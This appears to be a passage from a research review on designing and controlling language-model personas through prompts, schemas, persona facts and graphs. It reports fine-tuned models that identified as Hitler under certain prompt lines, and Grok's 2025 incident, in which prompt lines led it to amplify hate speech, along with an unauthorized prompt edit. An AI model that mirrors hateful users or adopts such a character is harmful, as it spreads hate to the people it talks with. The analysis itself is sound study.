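Designers usually revise a persona after writing it, so they also need to know what happens when they change a single line. The two-answer tests by Zhou and colleagues give some idea. Their short prompts each contained one statement about a persona, such as "You accept moderate risk". They combined every attribute with every question, so many of the pairs had no obvious connection. For example, one pair combined a leisure interest such as pottery with the question of whether men should have more right to a job when jobs are scarce.

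In the post-trained OLMo-3 model, changing an attribute's value shifted the log odds between the two answers by a root mean square of 1.72 across attributes and new questions. A shift of that size multiplies the odds by about 5.6. The figure was 2.05 in Tülu and 6.68 in Qwen2.5. A root mean square gives large effects extra weight, so the shift for a typical attribute and question may have been smaller. In a separate experiment, Zhou and colleagues combined a country with a preference about risk, planning or social life, and found that preferences unrelated to a question still influenced the choice.

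A trait line has much less effect in a long description than on its own. Zhou and colleagues inserted one trait line or replaced one field in synthetic profiles of up to several thousand tokens, excluding profiles whose other text repeated the edited attribute. In models without post-training, the edit had 2% to 10% of the effect it had on its own. In the three post-trained models for which they report the figure, it had about 9% to 12.5%. In post-trained OLMo-3, changing one line of a profile shifted the log odds by about 0.12, which changes the odds by roughly 13%.

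The reason is unclear. The rest of the profile might outweigh the edited line, or the line might lose influence because of the prompt's length or the line's position in it. Some effects were also so small that rounding errors affected them. In the Qwen2.5 base model, switching to more precise arithmetic changed the measured effects by more than their average size.

A long profile therefore protects a persona from the side effects of an edit, but also weakens the edit's intended effect. If the clerk's description runs to several pages, one new line about caution may hardly change the clerk's advice. The finding applies to opinions and choices. It doesn't show that the clerk would overlook a changed workplace when a customer asks about it directly. All the answers were also forced choices between A and B, which differ greatly from open dialogue.

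Changing the wording around a fixed persona also affects the model's answers. In five of six post-trained models, attribute effects measured under the old wording accounted for 69% to 81% of the squared size of the effects under the new wording. In Qwen3 they accounted for only 28%, but multiplying all the old effects by a single number raised this to 81%, so the new wording had mainly changed how strongly Qwen3 responded to personas in general. A designer who rewrites a template can therefore expect old measurements to be roughly right about the direction of the effects, but should check their strength again.

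A single line has its most striking effects on models whose weights already contain an unusual character. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined models that sometimes identified as Hitler after fine-tuning. Without a system prompt, they did so in 31% of cases. The instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!" raised this to 69%, while "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" lowered it to zero. In the framework's terms, the lines shifted probability towards or away from a state that the weights had made available. Neither line mentions Hitler, so a designer who read only the prompt would have had no reason to suspect that the state was there. The rate of harmful or otherwise misaligned answers on other questions ranged from 3% to 19% across system prompts, with no clear pattern.

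### Role and style

Role and style can influence a persona's apparent temperament as much as the personality instruction does. Nagao and colleagues measured this by having GPT-5.2 hold ten-turn dialogues under every combination of six personality instructions (high on one Big Five trait, or no instruction), three roles (chat partner, electronics salesperson or customer) and three styles (emotional, rational or unspecified). They generated 1,080 dialogues each in English and Japanese. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated how strongly each trait came across.

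For each trait, Nagao and colleagues estimated how much of the variation in the English ratings each factor explained. Style explained 41% of the variation in conscientiousness, while the instruction to be conscientious explained only 7%. For agreeableness, style explained 40% and the instruction 12%. For neuroticism, the instruction explained 68% and style only 5%. For openness, the instruction explained 31% and the role 25%. The interaction between the two explained another 14%, meaning that the same instruction to be open had different effects in different roles.

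If a designer wants a clerk who seems conscientious, asking for a rational style may therefore work better than asking for conscientiousness. But the rational style also made the chat partner seem less extraverted and less open. An emotional style made the chat partner seem less conscientious even when the prompt asked for high conscientiousness, though it didn't do this to the salesperson or the customer. The salesperson role also had a strong effect of its own. Salespeople with different personality instructions came across as rather similar, except when the prompt asked for neuroticism.

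The trait instructions may have had weak effects partly because the prompts asked only for high levels of a trait. If the default model already sounds agreeable and conscientious, telling it to be more so can change little. The ratings also came from a model, and no human readers checked them. When Nagao and colleagues had a second model rate the English dialogues, its scores correlated with the first model's at 0.90 for neuroticism but only 0.50 for agreeableness, so the agreeableness results are the least certain.

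### Grok in July 2025

The best-documented public failure caused by a few lines of instructions involved Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI that replies to users who tag it in posts on X. In early July 2025, Grok praised Adolf Hitler as an effective leader and called itself "MechaHitler", according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. xAI later published an explanation, which *Groks instructies* reprints.

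According to xAI, a software update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 began adding eleven outdated instructions to Grok's prompt. The underlying language model did not change. When staff noticed the bad replies the next morning, they ran ablations, which remove parts of a system to see which ones matter, and traced the behaviour to three lines. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response. The third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging.

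xAI described two main effects. In some circumstances Grok ignored its core values in order to be engaging, and it reinforced whatever leanings users had already brought to a thread, including hate speech. xAI switched Grok's replies on X off at 3:13 p.m. on July 8, about 16 hours after the update. It then deleted the added instructions and tested the system again, partly by simulating the posts and threads that had set off the bad replies.

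This is good evidence for one advantage of a written persona. Staff could remove candidate lines, see what changed and delete the ones responsible without retraining the model. They could not have done this with a habit in the weights. The case is much less encouraging about predictability. Two of the three lines were meant to produce replies that suit the conversation and sound human, which many designers want. These lines would do little harm in a friendly thread, but in a hateful one, a model that matches the tone joins in the hate. The bookstore clerk example had the same problem, with one instruction applied to two kinds of customer, but the consequences here are far worse.

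Writing a persona down also helps only if someone reads the text that actually reaches the model. xAI had published a prompt for Grok, and PolitiFact reports that over the July 4 weekend the company added a line telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". *xAI explains the Grok Nazi meltdown* points out that xAI blamed different lines for the meltdown, though a reader of the published prompt would naturally have suspected the July 4 line.

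Outsiders cannot verify much of this explanation. xAI's statement gives no figures from its ablations, so it is hard to say how much the published line contributed. The weights must have contributed something too, because none of the added instructions mentions Hitler. An expert quoted in Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* thought Grok's training data might have become more hateful over time, but said this was hard to judge without seeing the data. However, the added instructions would explain why the change was so sudden, which a gradual drift in the data would not.

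In a test closer to a controlled experiment, The New York Times gave Grok the system prompts that xAI had used at different times and asked it 41 political questions under each, according to The Decoder. By July 11, xAI's changes had moved more than half of the answers to the right. A business version of Grok without these prompts gave much more neutral answers, which suggests that the prompts caused most of the slant. But about a third of the answers had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to a Times passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). Musk had complained that Grok was too progressive, so on those questions the edits worked against their apparent purpose.

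When a persona is easy to edit, unauthorized edits are easy too. On May 14, 2025, someone changed Grok's system prompt without authorization, and Grok began making statements about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI restored the earlier prompt and, in a statement two days later, blamed the unauthorized change, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports.

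Gaps in the text also caused problems. In a later statement that Willison (2025) quotes, xAI explained that its newer model, Grok 4, had no surname. When users asked for one, it searched the web, found a viral meme about the July incident and picked up the name "MechaHitler". When they asked for its opinion on a topic, it reasoned that an AI has none and searched for what xAI or Musk had said. xAI dealt with both problems by changing the prompts again.

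## Event schemas as written personas

Grok 4's written persona didn't include a surname, so the model took one from the web. A designer can avoid that kind of accident by having a language model write missing details in advance and storing them as text. Kane and Schubert built such a system for their 2023 paper, which argued against implicit personas. They used GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model now several generations old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

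### The bookstore schema

Most written personas at the time were short lists of facts. Kane and Schubert objected that people seldom reveal themselves that way. If one person mentions a sport, the other is likely to describe how their own games usually go. Such a description draws on habitual knowledge, which covers what someone regularly does rather than what happened on one occasion.

They stored each habit as an event schema. *Flexible Dialogue Management for Virtual Conversational Agents Using Semantically Rich Event Schemas* (Kane, 2023) traces the idea to Bartlett's work of 1932 and relates it to the "frames" and "scripts" of 1970s AI research. In the 2023 system, a schema has six parts, ⟨H, Pr, S, Po, G, E⟩. The table shows them with lines from the bookstore clerk's schema.

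| Part | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Header (H) | The activity as a whole | "I work in a bookstore." |
| Preconditions (Pr) | What is true before it starts | "My shift has started." |
| Static conditions (S) | What stays true throughout | "The bookstore is stocked with books." |
| Postconditions (Po) | What is true afterwards | "Some customers have purchased books." |
| Goals (G) | What the people involved want | "The customers' goal is to find the books they want to purchase." |
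| Episodes (E) | The usual steps | "I welcome the customers and ask if they need any assistance." |

The designer wrote only the header. A model supplied everything else, and all of it would be true of almost any bookstore clerk.

### From a fact to a reply

The system first gives GPT-3.5-turbo one persona fact and asks for a "generic passage", a short text about how the activity in that fact typically goes. The prompt includes a definition of the term and two examples. A second prompt asks the model to turn the passage into a schema. This prompt includes a blank template and one worked example, about a grandmother who used to bake pies on Saturdays. The model has to add details the passage leaves out, such as what each person wants.

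Dror, Wang and Roth (2022), in *Zero-Shot On-the-Fly Event Schema Induction*, had already used a model to generate documents about events such as a pandemic or the planning of a wedding, and then built schemas from those documents. In most of the scenarios they examined, evaluators considered these schemas more complete than ones people had made. But the schemas describe weddings in general, while Kane and Schubert wanted to know what a particular persona usually does at weddings.

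During a conversation, the system has to choose which schema to use. A separate small network converts every schema, every sentence in it and the user's last message into vectors, and the system compares them by cosine similarity:

sim(a, b) = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

It picks the schema most similar to the user's message, ranks that schema's sentences by the same measure, and puts the header and the top five sentences into the prompt.

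This rule always returns a schema, even when none is relevant to the message. In one example, a user asks a pregnant persona whether she goes to church. The system retrieved her schema about preparing for a baby, and the model replied that she didn't and was focusing on the baby's arrival, then went on to talk about check-ups and the nursery. Kane and Schubert list this as a failure and suggest that a larger dialogue manager should decide when a habit is worth mentioning.

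Much of the schema's structure also seems not to reach the model. In their one full prompt that shows this, the selected sentences appear in a single list under "Relevant facts", without labels for what comes before or after the activity. That may explain why a persona who has just bought her first home says she is busy unpacking and will relax once everything is in place, then says the house is now decorated to her liking. Both statements are based on the schema, but they belong to different times.

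Once the facts are in the prompt, the system can produce a reply in two ways. Let F be the schema facts, B the background on the two speakers (including the original persona facts), and U the conversation so far. In free generation, the model simply writes the next reply:

reply ∼ LLM(F, B, U).

In paraphrase generation, the designer also supplies a sentence û that the reply should express, and the prompt contains three worked examples X of how to rewrite such a sentence:

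reply ∼ LLM(F, B, X, U, û).

The prompt tells the model to use the relevant facts but not to change the meaning of the original.

### What the experiments measured

Kane and Schubert tested both methods on PersonaChat, a collection of conversations in which people played personas made up of a few short facts. The baseline was the same model with the persona facts and the conversation in its prompt, but no schema. For the paraphrase method, they used the human's original reply as the sentence to rewrite.

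| | Baseline | Schema, free generation | Schema, paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona facts in the prompt | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Schema facts in the prompt | No | Yes | Yes |
| Intended sentence in the prompt | No | No | Yes |
| Average length of reply (baseline = 1) | 1 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Similarity in meaning to the intended reply | 35.6 | 35.0 | 55.6 |
| Overlap in wording with the intended reply (ROUGE-L) | 19.3 | 19.8 | 34.6 |

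They measured control with similarity scores, comparing sentences in the generated reply with sentences in the human one and averaging the closest matches. Schemas alone barely changed the similarity in meaning (35.0 against 35.6). Adding the intended sentence raised it by about 20 points.

They also hired crowd workers to compare pairs of replies from 100 randomly chosen conversations. The workers found paraphrase more engaging than the baseline in 46.8% of comparisons and less engaging in 21.1%, with the rest tied. Free generation with schemas beat the baseline 39.5% to 24.2%. Its lead on relevance, 37.4% to 22.6%, was not statistically significant.

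These judgments are weak evidence. Agreement between workers on engagement was only 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Workers spent an average of about twelve seconds reading and judging each pair. The schema replies were also far longer, and a hurried reader may well mistake length for engagement. The same workers preferred the baseline to human-written replies, which were the shortest of all, by 43% to 23%.

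A longer reply isn't always better. When a user said they had lost their job at Petsmart after two years, the baseline asked why. The version with the bookstore schema said it was sorry and suggested that the user's knowledge of pets might help in finding books on the subject. Kane and Schubert acknowledge that a short question can show interest or empathy, that some situations call for a brief emotional response instead of a story, and that stories about habits may become repetitive over a conversation.

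In a third test, of the schemas themselves, workers rated how typical a sentence was of the activity in its header, from 1 (very untypical) to 5 (very typical). Sentences with their own headers averaged 3.50, and sentences paired with a header from an unrelated schema averaged 2.82. The difference was largest for preconditions (3.65 against 2.51) and smallest for postconditions (3.23 against 2.93). The mismatched sentences scored surprisingly close to the neutral 3, perhaps partly because many of the sentences fit almost any activity. For example, "I feel refreshed and clear-minded", a postcondition of taking a walk, could also follow a nap or a swim.

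The ratings show that the schemas mostly described their activities sensibly. They don't show whether a schema suits the persona, because the workers saw only one sentence and one header, without the persona's other facts. The model also wrote each passage from a single fact, so the method doesn't prevent the schema for one fact from contradicting another fact about the same person.

### A comparison between written personas

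Every version of the system had the persona facts in its prompt, so the experiment compares a thin written persona with richer ones. Comparing written personas with personas from the weights would require a version with no facts in its prompt, or one trained on a character's dialogues. *ANIMASK* (2026), a study of role play in simulated story worlds, describes the written card that goes into every prompt for a character and a procedure of the first kind for removing the persona.

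The printed examples show that the weights still influence the model's replies when it has a written persona. One persona likes hamburgers, lives in a house and takes walks. When a user said they were single and asked about the persona, the baseline replied that it was "a system" without a personal life. The version with a schema said that it was a computer program and couldn't marry, but that it lived in a house, liked to walk in the woods and had special shoes for it. The schema added details to the default persona but did not replace it.

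Only the paraphrase version said that it was married, as the human had. It also matched the human in answering yes to the question about church. The persona facts didn't mention religion, and both versions that had to infer an answer said no. On both questions, the designer's sentence supplied an answer that the facts and the schema had left open.

It is unclear how much the schema contributed to that control, because Kane and Schubert did not test a version that had the intended sentence but no schema. Such a version might have scored just as well or better. A system that repeated the sentence word for word would have scored 100 for similarity in meaning, so 55.6 also reflects how much the paraphrase changed. Kane and Schubert chose scoring that is lenient about additions because a good paraphrase might tell a story before getting to the point, but this means a reply can score well while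 containing things the designer never intended.

The test is also a little unfair to schemas. A message about losing a job has many good replies, and no description of a clerk could lead a model to the one a particular person happened to give. A fairer test would measure the effects of editing the schema, such as changing the bookstore to a bakery, but the paper doesn't include one.

The paraphrase result has a different weakness. The intended sentences came from people who had already read the user's message, whereas a designer has to write them before the conversation starts, and the system then has to choose the right one. Kane and Schubert assume that a suitable sentence is available.

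### Paraphrasing what a designer wrote

Later work on therapy chatbots tested sentences that experts had written in advance. In *Script-Strategy Aligned Generation* (Sun, de Wit and colleagues, 2024), fifteen people with degrees in clinical or health psychology wrote more than 1,800 lines of dialogue on 26 topics to encourage physical activity. The lines form trees, in which the user's answer determines what the chatbot should say next.

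Forty-three participants talked to four chatbots. One followed the script exactly, and the other three used OpenAI's GPT-4o. Of these three, the first had only a description of its role as a psychotherapist, the method and the topic. The researchers fine-tuned the second on the scripts. The third had the scripts in its prompt and, at each turn, could choose only among the next steps that the tree allowed.

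| Chatbot | Share of the experts' questions asked |
|---|---|
| Fixed script | 98.8% |
| Role description only | 12.6% |
| Fine-tuned on the scripts | 70.2% |
| Scripts in the prompt | 96.4% |

The chatbot with only a role description could hardly have asked questions it had never seen, so it could have been a good therapist despite its low score. But the score shows that telling a model who it is gives a designer little control over what it will ask. The participants' ratings are more informative because they didn't depend on matching the script. Participants rated the chatbot with scripts in its prompt significantly higher than the one with only a role description for staying relevant and following the therapy method. They also found it more empathetic and engaging than the fixed script.

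This study comes closer than Kane and Schubert's to comparing written instructions with tendencies in the weights, because it used the same scripts to prompt one chatbot and fine-tune another. The prompt gave more control. But the prompted model also had a procedure for ruling out wrong turns that the fine-tuned model lacked, so the difference in control isn't due only to where the scripts were used.

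Because writing 1,800 lines is a lot of work, Sun and colleagues tried a version in which the model first chooses whether to ask a question, give advice or reflect on what the user has said. If it asks or advises, it paraphrases a line that an expert wrote. If it reflects, it writes freely, because they considered reflections less risky. This version needed less than 40% of the expert-written content, and in a ten-day trial they found it about as effective as the fully scripted one. With only 21 participants, the trial could easily have missed a moderate difference.

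Researchers at Kane and Schubert's university, Rochester, used schemas for SOPHIE, a simulated cancer patient with whom doctors can practise giving bad news. The first version did not use a large language model. According to *Validating a virtual human and automated feedback system for training doctor-patient communication* (2023), the team chose schemas over a model like GPT-3 "in order to have more control over the dialogue".

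A later version combined the two. *Schema-Based Dialogue Management* (Kane, 2024) includes a schema for the moment when SOPHIE doubts her prognosis. It records that she has lung cancer and an uncle Fred who outlived his prognosis, and it supplies the line "Can I trust your prognosis?" The model might have her say that she has trouble trusting the prognosis because of what happened to Fred. The designer decides both what SOPHIE says and which part of her past she may mention. The schema describes a step in the conversation instead of a habit, but the model paraphrases it in the same way.

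Paraphrasing introduces its own errors. In the 2023 experiment, the model sometimes ignored the sentence it was given to paraphrase or swapped the speakers. A persona of a third-grader who loves Disney World told the user, "I know you love Disney world", though the user had never said so. SOPHIE's model similarly answered as the doctor on occasion. Kane found this less common with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5-turbo, and eventually had GPT-4 check each reply and rewrite it if it found a mistake. These errors were probably due more to the models of the time than to paraphrasing itself. Still, Kane and Schubert warned against using their method where a wrong paraphrase could have serious consequences.

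SOPHIE seems to be useful. *AI Standardized Patient Improves Human Conversations in Advanced Cancer Care* (Haut, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial in which 26 health professionals and students practised with SOPHIE while 25 others read a paper on the same skills. On a scale from 0 to 1, communication scores rose by 0.15 in the first group and 0.06 in the second. The trial doesn't show whether schemas helped, because the readers had neither a patient to talk to nor any feedback.

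### Writing the details once and keeping them

Kane and Schubert drew their schemas from a model's weights, the same source they criticize in their paper. They describe the model as containing an implicit distribution over stories about an activity, from which the system draws one. The clerk's working day is as much a product of the weights as a detail the model makes up while talking, but the system draws it once, before the conversation, and stores it.

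That alone makes answers more stable. Suppose the persona facts don't mention when the clerk starts work, and the weights would produce "morning" with probability 0.5, "afternoon" with 0.3 and "evening" with 0.2. If the model makes up an answer in each conversation, the probability that two conversations agree is

0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38.

Suppose the system has drawn "evening" and written it into the schema. If the model receives this line and follows it 95% of the time, two conversations agree with a probability of at least 0.95², or about 0.90. This holds even if nobody reads the schema, and even if "evening" is a silly answer.

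The other benefits depend on someone reading the text. A designer can find the evening shift before any user does, and change it. If the clerk says something strange, the designer can look up which sentences the system retrieved for that reply. Generating schemas is also inexpensive. Kane and Schubert did it for the whole PersonaChat test set in 16 hours for about $11. They considered this too slow for writing schemas during a conversation, but a designer with one persona needs only a handful.

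Editing a schema takes some care, because one idea can appear in several places. To make the clerk incompetent, a designer might delete the static condition that the clerk knows a lot about books. But one of the episodes still says that the clerk uses "knowledge of the store's inventory" to help customers, and the retrieval step may select that line instead.

A larger problem is that stored text keeps the biases of the model that wrote it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed this with simulated American voters in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*. They took each voter's age, sex, race and state from census data, then had language models add more and more detail, from income and occupation to free-form descriptions. The more the models wrote, the further the simulated votes moved from the real ones. When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote full descriptions and cast the votes, the Democrats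 won every state in the simulated 2024 election. Personas with more model-written detail were also more likely to prefer an expensive green car to a cheap one, and *La La Land* to *Transformers*. The pattern persisted when one model wrote the personas and another answered for them.

*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) seems to find the opposite, reporting that more detailed personas leave the model less room to add its own preferences. In some cases, specific details in a profile moved the model's neuroticism score from extremely low to more moderate. But this finding concerns profiles that are realistic as well as detailed, and the same study warns of a double bias when profiles are synthetic. The two results are compatible if detail restricts the answering model regardless of where the detail came from. A realistic profile would then move the answers towards those of a real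 person, while an invented one would move them towards what the model that wrote the profile treats as typical.

Unrepresentative details don't matter much for a single fictional clerk, as long as the designer likes them. Stereotypes are a more serious concern. *The Personality Trap* (2026) found that several models greatly overrepresented LGBTQ+ and non-binary people when asked for personas with the highest level of psychoticism, a trait associated with coldness and aggression. A designer who wants a rude clerk could get a sexual or gender identity they didn't ask for, and might not notice the connection from one persona. Kane and Schubert say that someone would need to vet their schemas for harmful content.

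Vetting would also catch plainer mistakes, such as the line "I have unpacked boxes to unpack" in one schema for moving into a first home. *Drafting Event Schemas using Language Models* (2023) recommends that a language model draft the schema and people then correct it. In that study, the models' drafts already overlapped substantially with the events that people had chosen. *ANIMASK* checks for a different fault, rewriting or dropping any entry on a character's card that would reveal how the story continues.

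*MemoryForge* (Tang and Guo, 2026) goes much further than one passage per fact. It starts with a brief description and has a model write an entire life, with summaries of each period, recurring activities much like Kane and Schubert's habits, and detailed scenes of important moments. The system writes all this before deployment and retrieves from it during conversations. On a role-play test with 200 personas, in which models graded the answers from 1 to 5, GPT-5.4-Mini scored 4.61 with these memories and 4.14 with the original description. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the scores were 4.71 and 4.54. However, the generated memories lowered GPT-5.4-Mini's score for staying civil when provoked from 4.97 to 4.52.

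Adding generated detail doesn't always improve a persona. A second test used descriptions that experts had written and that were already detailed. When GPT-5.4-Mini had only these descriptions, its simulated users showed 88.4% of the specified writing-style features. MemoryForge raised this to 90.6%, but four other methods of expanding the text lowered it to between 72% and 78%. Tang and Guo suspect that these four methods added details that were redundant or conflicted with the original. If so, having a model elaborate on a carefully written persona can make the simulated user less faithful to it, even though the designer can read every added word.

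They also removed each kind of memory in turn. Removing the recurring activities had only a moderate effect, while removing the detailed scenes did the most damage to how the persona spoke, what it chose to do and how it justified its choices. Kane and Schubert had expected something like this. They called the content of their schemas "somewhat banal" and wrote that conversations often depend on particular experiences and memories. The clerk's schema, for example, includes customers who come in looking for books but no particular customer whom the clerk remembers.

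## Whether written facts and their format improve control

Kane and Schubert's experiment did not show what persona facts contribute on their own, and their event schemas changed a persona's content and arrangement at the same time. A designer needs to know the effect of each separately. The bookstore clerk's behavior might depend heavily on having written facts but stay the same whether those facts are written as a list, a paragraph or a table.

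### Models with and without persona facts

PersonaChat, the dataset Kane and Schubert used, came from an experiment that did include models without a persona. For *Personalizing Dialogue Agents* (2018), Zhang, Dinan and colleagues had crowd workers write 1,155 personas of at least five short sentences each. Other workers played these personas in 10,907 conversations. The researchers then trained small neural networks, far weaker than today's language models, to continue the conversations with or without the persona.

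In the main test, a model had to pick the reply a person had really given from 20 candidates, so guessing would succeed 5% of the time. One model, the profile memory network, converted the conversation so far into a vector q and each persona fact into a vector pᵢ. It added the facts to the conversation in proportion to their relevance:

q⁺ = q + Σᵢ sᵢ pᵢ, where sᵢ = exp(sim(q, pᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(sim(q, pⱼ)).

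Here sim measures how similar two vectors are. The model chose the candidate reply most similar to q⁺. If a customer asks the clerk about work, the fact about the bookstore gets a large weight, which makes the model more likely to choose a reply about books.

| Model | No persona | Original facts | Reworded facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | 21.4% | 41.0% | 20.7% |
| Learned word vectors | 31.8% | 49.1% | 32.2% |
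| Profile memory | 31.8% | 50.9% | 35.4% |
| Profile memory with stored past dialogues | 34.9% | 51.1% | 35.1% |

The original facts raised accuracy by 16 to 20 percentage points, but most of this gain came from shared words. For the last column, a second group of workers rewrote every fact without its main words, so that "My father worked for Ford" might become "My dad worked in the car industry". The rewritten facts raised accuracy by at most 3.6 points. Some rewrites also changed the meaning ("likes basketball" could become "is a fan of Michael Jordan"), so they may have removed some information as well as the matching words.

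In 2018, the format of the facts mattered for models that wrote their own replies, at least for networks that were poor at using a long input. Placing the facts in front of the conversation made the model worse at predicting the human reply, raising perplexity from 38.1 to 40.5. Storing each fact as a separate memory entry lowered perplexity to 34.5.

Zhang and colleagues also had people hold 100 conversations with each version of the models and rate them from 1 to 5. With persona facts, the consistency rating rose from 3.36 to 3.44 for the best ranking model and from 2.98 to 3.14 for the best writing model. The ratings varied so much that each difference has a standard error of about 0.19, so chance could easily explain both, although the researchers counted them as an improvement.

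The facts had a much clearer effect on recognition. After the chat, raters saw two personas and guessed which one their partner had. They recognized the ranking model's persona 81% of the time when it had the facts and 59% when it didn't. For the writing model, the figures were 72% and 51%. But the facts also made the ranking model less engaging (3.50 against 3.88), possibly because it talked about itself too much. In a separate analysis, the human partner's persona was easier to infer from the replies of the model without a persona, which suggests that its replies focused more on the other person.

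Current models use written facts far more readily. In *Controlling and Assessing Appropriate Persona Use in LLM-based Dialogue Generation*, Shin, Lee and Lim (2026) ran Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, DeepSeek-chat and GPT-4.1 on PersonaChat with different selections of facts. A classifier scored consistency, adding credit when a reply implied a persona fact and deducting it when the reply contradicted one. For messages on a topic the persona covered, the average score was 0.07 without facts, 0.62 with only the facts on that topic, and 0.87 with the whole persona.

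Part of this gap is inevitable, since a model can hardly imply facts it was not given. The score also rises when a model mentions facts, whether or not they fit. Even when the user's message had nothing to do with the persona, the score rose from 0.11 to 0.92. It had almost no correlation (0.026) with human judgments of whether a reply used the persona appropriately. For on-topic messages, similarity in meaning to the human reply stayed between 0.833 and 0.835 under every selection of facts. The facts strongly influence what a modern model talks about, but this comparison provides no evidence that they make its replies more like a person's.

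A persona of only a few words can also change behaviour that the designer did not mean to change. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected real requests in which users had given a model a role, and made a copy of each request without the role. One request was for Python code to detect sepsis in patients with brain or spinal injuries. Its two versions differed only in the words "as a data scientist", and both required exactly eight sentences and a fixed closing phrase.

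The role made answers more expert in six of the eight models, by 8 to 20 points on a 100-point scale, and barely changed expertise in the other two, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the sepsis example, the answer with the role warned that the large amounts of fluid normally given for sepsis can be dangerous after a brain injury, while the answer without it described a generic prediction method. But in all eight models, the role reduced the share of answers that met every explicit constraint, such as a word count or a forbidden word, by 17 to 30 percentage points. A program checked the constraints, so a biased judge can't explain the drop, and adjusting for answer length didn't remove it.

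Adding a role was better at producing the intended change than at avoiding other changes. But a job title isn't a set of persona facts, so the clerk's two sentences might do less damage.

### Prose, graphs and retrieval

*Beyond Simple Personas* (Pal and Traum, 2025) compared several ways of giving a model the same character. The characters were Sergeant Blackwell, a sarcastic virtual soldier, and the twins Ada and Grace, guides at Boston's Museum of Science. All three had once talked to museum visitors, and writers had prepared 96 different responses for Blackwell and 136 for the twins. The researchers gave this material to GPT-4o in three forms.

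The first was a prose summary that a language model had written from the prepared answers. For the second, a model broke the answers down into a knowledge graph, a set of triples that each link a subject to an object by a relation. The clerk's job would be written as (clerk, works in, bookstore). The prompt contained the whole graph as text. The third was retrieval, which found the three stored questions most similar to the visitor's and put them in the prompt with their answers. The comparison was an older system, NPCEditor, which only picks one of the prepared responses.

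| | Summary | Graph | Retrieval | Prepared responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual support, Blackwell (0 to 1) | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.36 | – |
| Factual support, twins (0 to 1) | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.77 | – |
| Relevance, Blackwell (out of 5) | 4.46 | 4.53 | 4.35 | 3.46 |
| Relevance, twins (out of 5) | 4.53 | 4.67 | 4.41 | 3.29 |
| Match with character, Blackwell (out of 5) | 3.85 | 3.65 | 3.94 | 4.18 |
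| Match with character, twins (out of 5) | 3.98 | 3.85 | 4.00 | 4.04 |
| Characters per reply, Blackwell | 252 | 204 | 342 | – |
| Characters per reply, twins | 430 | 220 | 489 | – |

A hallucination-detection model scored factual support, using all of the character's prepared lines. The graph had the highest factual support for both sets of characters, and Pal and Traum conclude that structure reduces hallucination. The graph's lead over the summary on relevance was small, and for Blackwell it was not statistically significant.

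Reply length may also explain the results. For both sets of characters, the version with the shortest replies had the most support and the version with the longest had the least. A short reply has less room for invented details, and a refusal has none. When a visitor asked which twin was older, the graph version replied that it didn't have that information. The writers had prepared a joke for this question, in which Grace's program finished twenty minutes before Ada's. The conversion into triples had evidently dropped the joke, but the retrieval version found and used it.

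The summary version also had gaps. When asked about Norman Cahners, the publisher after whom part of the museum is named, it replied that it had no information, although the prepared lines describe him. When asked about Blackwell's favourite music, it replied that a virtual creation has no personal preferences, while the other versions named Johnny Cash and Bob Dylan. The summary and the graph for Blackwell were about equally long, at 2,080 and 2,182 tokens, but they evidently didn't contain the same facts. Isolating the effect of the format would require also testing the graph's triples written out as ordinary sentences.

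With retrieval, the model came closer to the character's voice than with the graph or the summary, because it saw the writers' own lines. The prompt for Blackwell had only 110 tokens, and the reply began after 0.4 seconds instead of more than three. But three stored answers seldom cover everything a reply might touch on, and the model made up the rest. A designer could reasonably prefer retrieval for a spoken character who needs charm, and the graph for one who must not invent things. However, all of these results are for single questions, and language models did the scoring.

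### Graphs as training material

Designers can also use graphs to produce training data. In *ThinkPersona*, Cai, Chen and colleagues (2026) built graphs of real people from 1,201 YouTube interviews, covering basic information, values, relationships, life events and the influence of those events. One model then interviewed another, which looked up relevant triples, wrote out its reasoning and answered in character. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the resulting 23,401 examples. The finished model, ThinkPersona, reasons about an ordinary persona description before replying, without looking anything up in a graph.

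They also tested versions with parts of the method missing, which makes it possible to separate the graph's effect from the training's. The table shows two of their measures: the share of well-known characters for whom the model's questionnaire answers matched the expected personality on every dimension, and the share of factual statements in longer interviews that contradicted the persona.

| Version | Full personality match | Contradictions |
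|---|---|---|
| Original model | 35.3% | 6.4% |
| Graph retrieval, no training | 35.3% | 14.2% |
| Training without graphs | 17.6% | 13.8% |
| Training with graphs, no written reasoning | 29.4% | 14.6% |
| Training with graphs and reasoning (ThinkPersona) | 41.2% | 6.0% |

Retrieving from a graph without training the model left the personality match unchanged and more than doubled the contradictions. Training without graphs made both measures worse. Only the complete method beat the original model, so neither the graph nor the training alone explains the improvement.

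The comparison shows that accurate facts make better training data than invented ones, but it doesn't show that the graph's structure helped. In the version without graphs, the model that wrote the training examples could not see the recorded facts and had to rely on its own knowledge. Cai and colleagues did not train a version on the same facts in prose, which might have done just as well.

The improvement is also small. The percentages for personality match are all multiples of one seventeenth, so the test probably had 17 characters, of which ThinkPersona got seven right and the original model six. The difference in contradictions, 6.0% against 6.4%, is within the variation between runs. The original model repeated slightly more of the given facts (9.4% of its statements against 8.9%). ThinkPersona's answers were also less predictable. When the researchers repeated the questionnaires, its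 answers to individual items had a standard deviation of 10.8, against 8.7 for the original model.

### One profile, two formats

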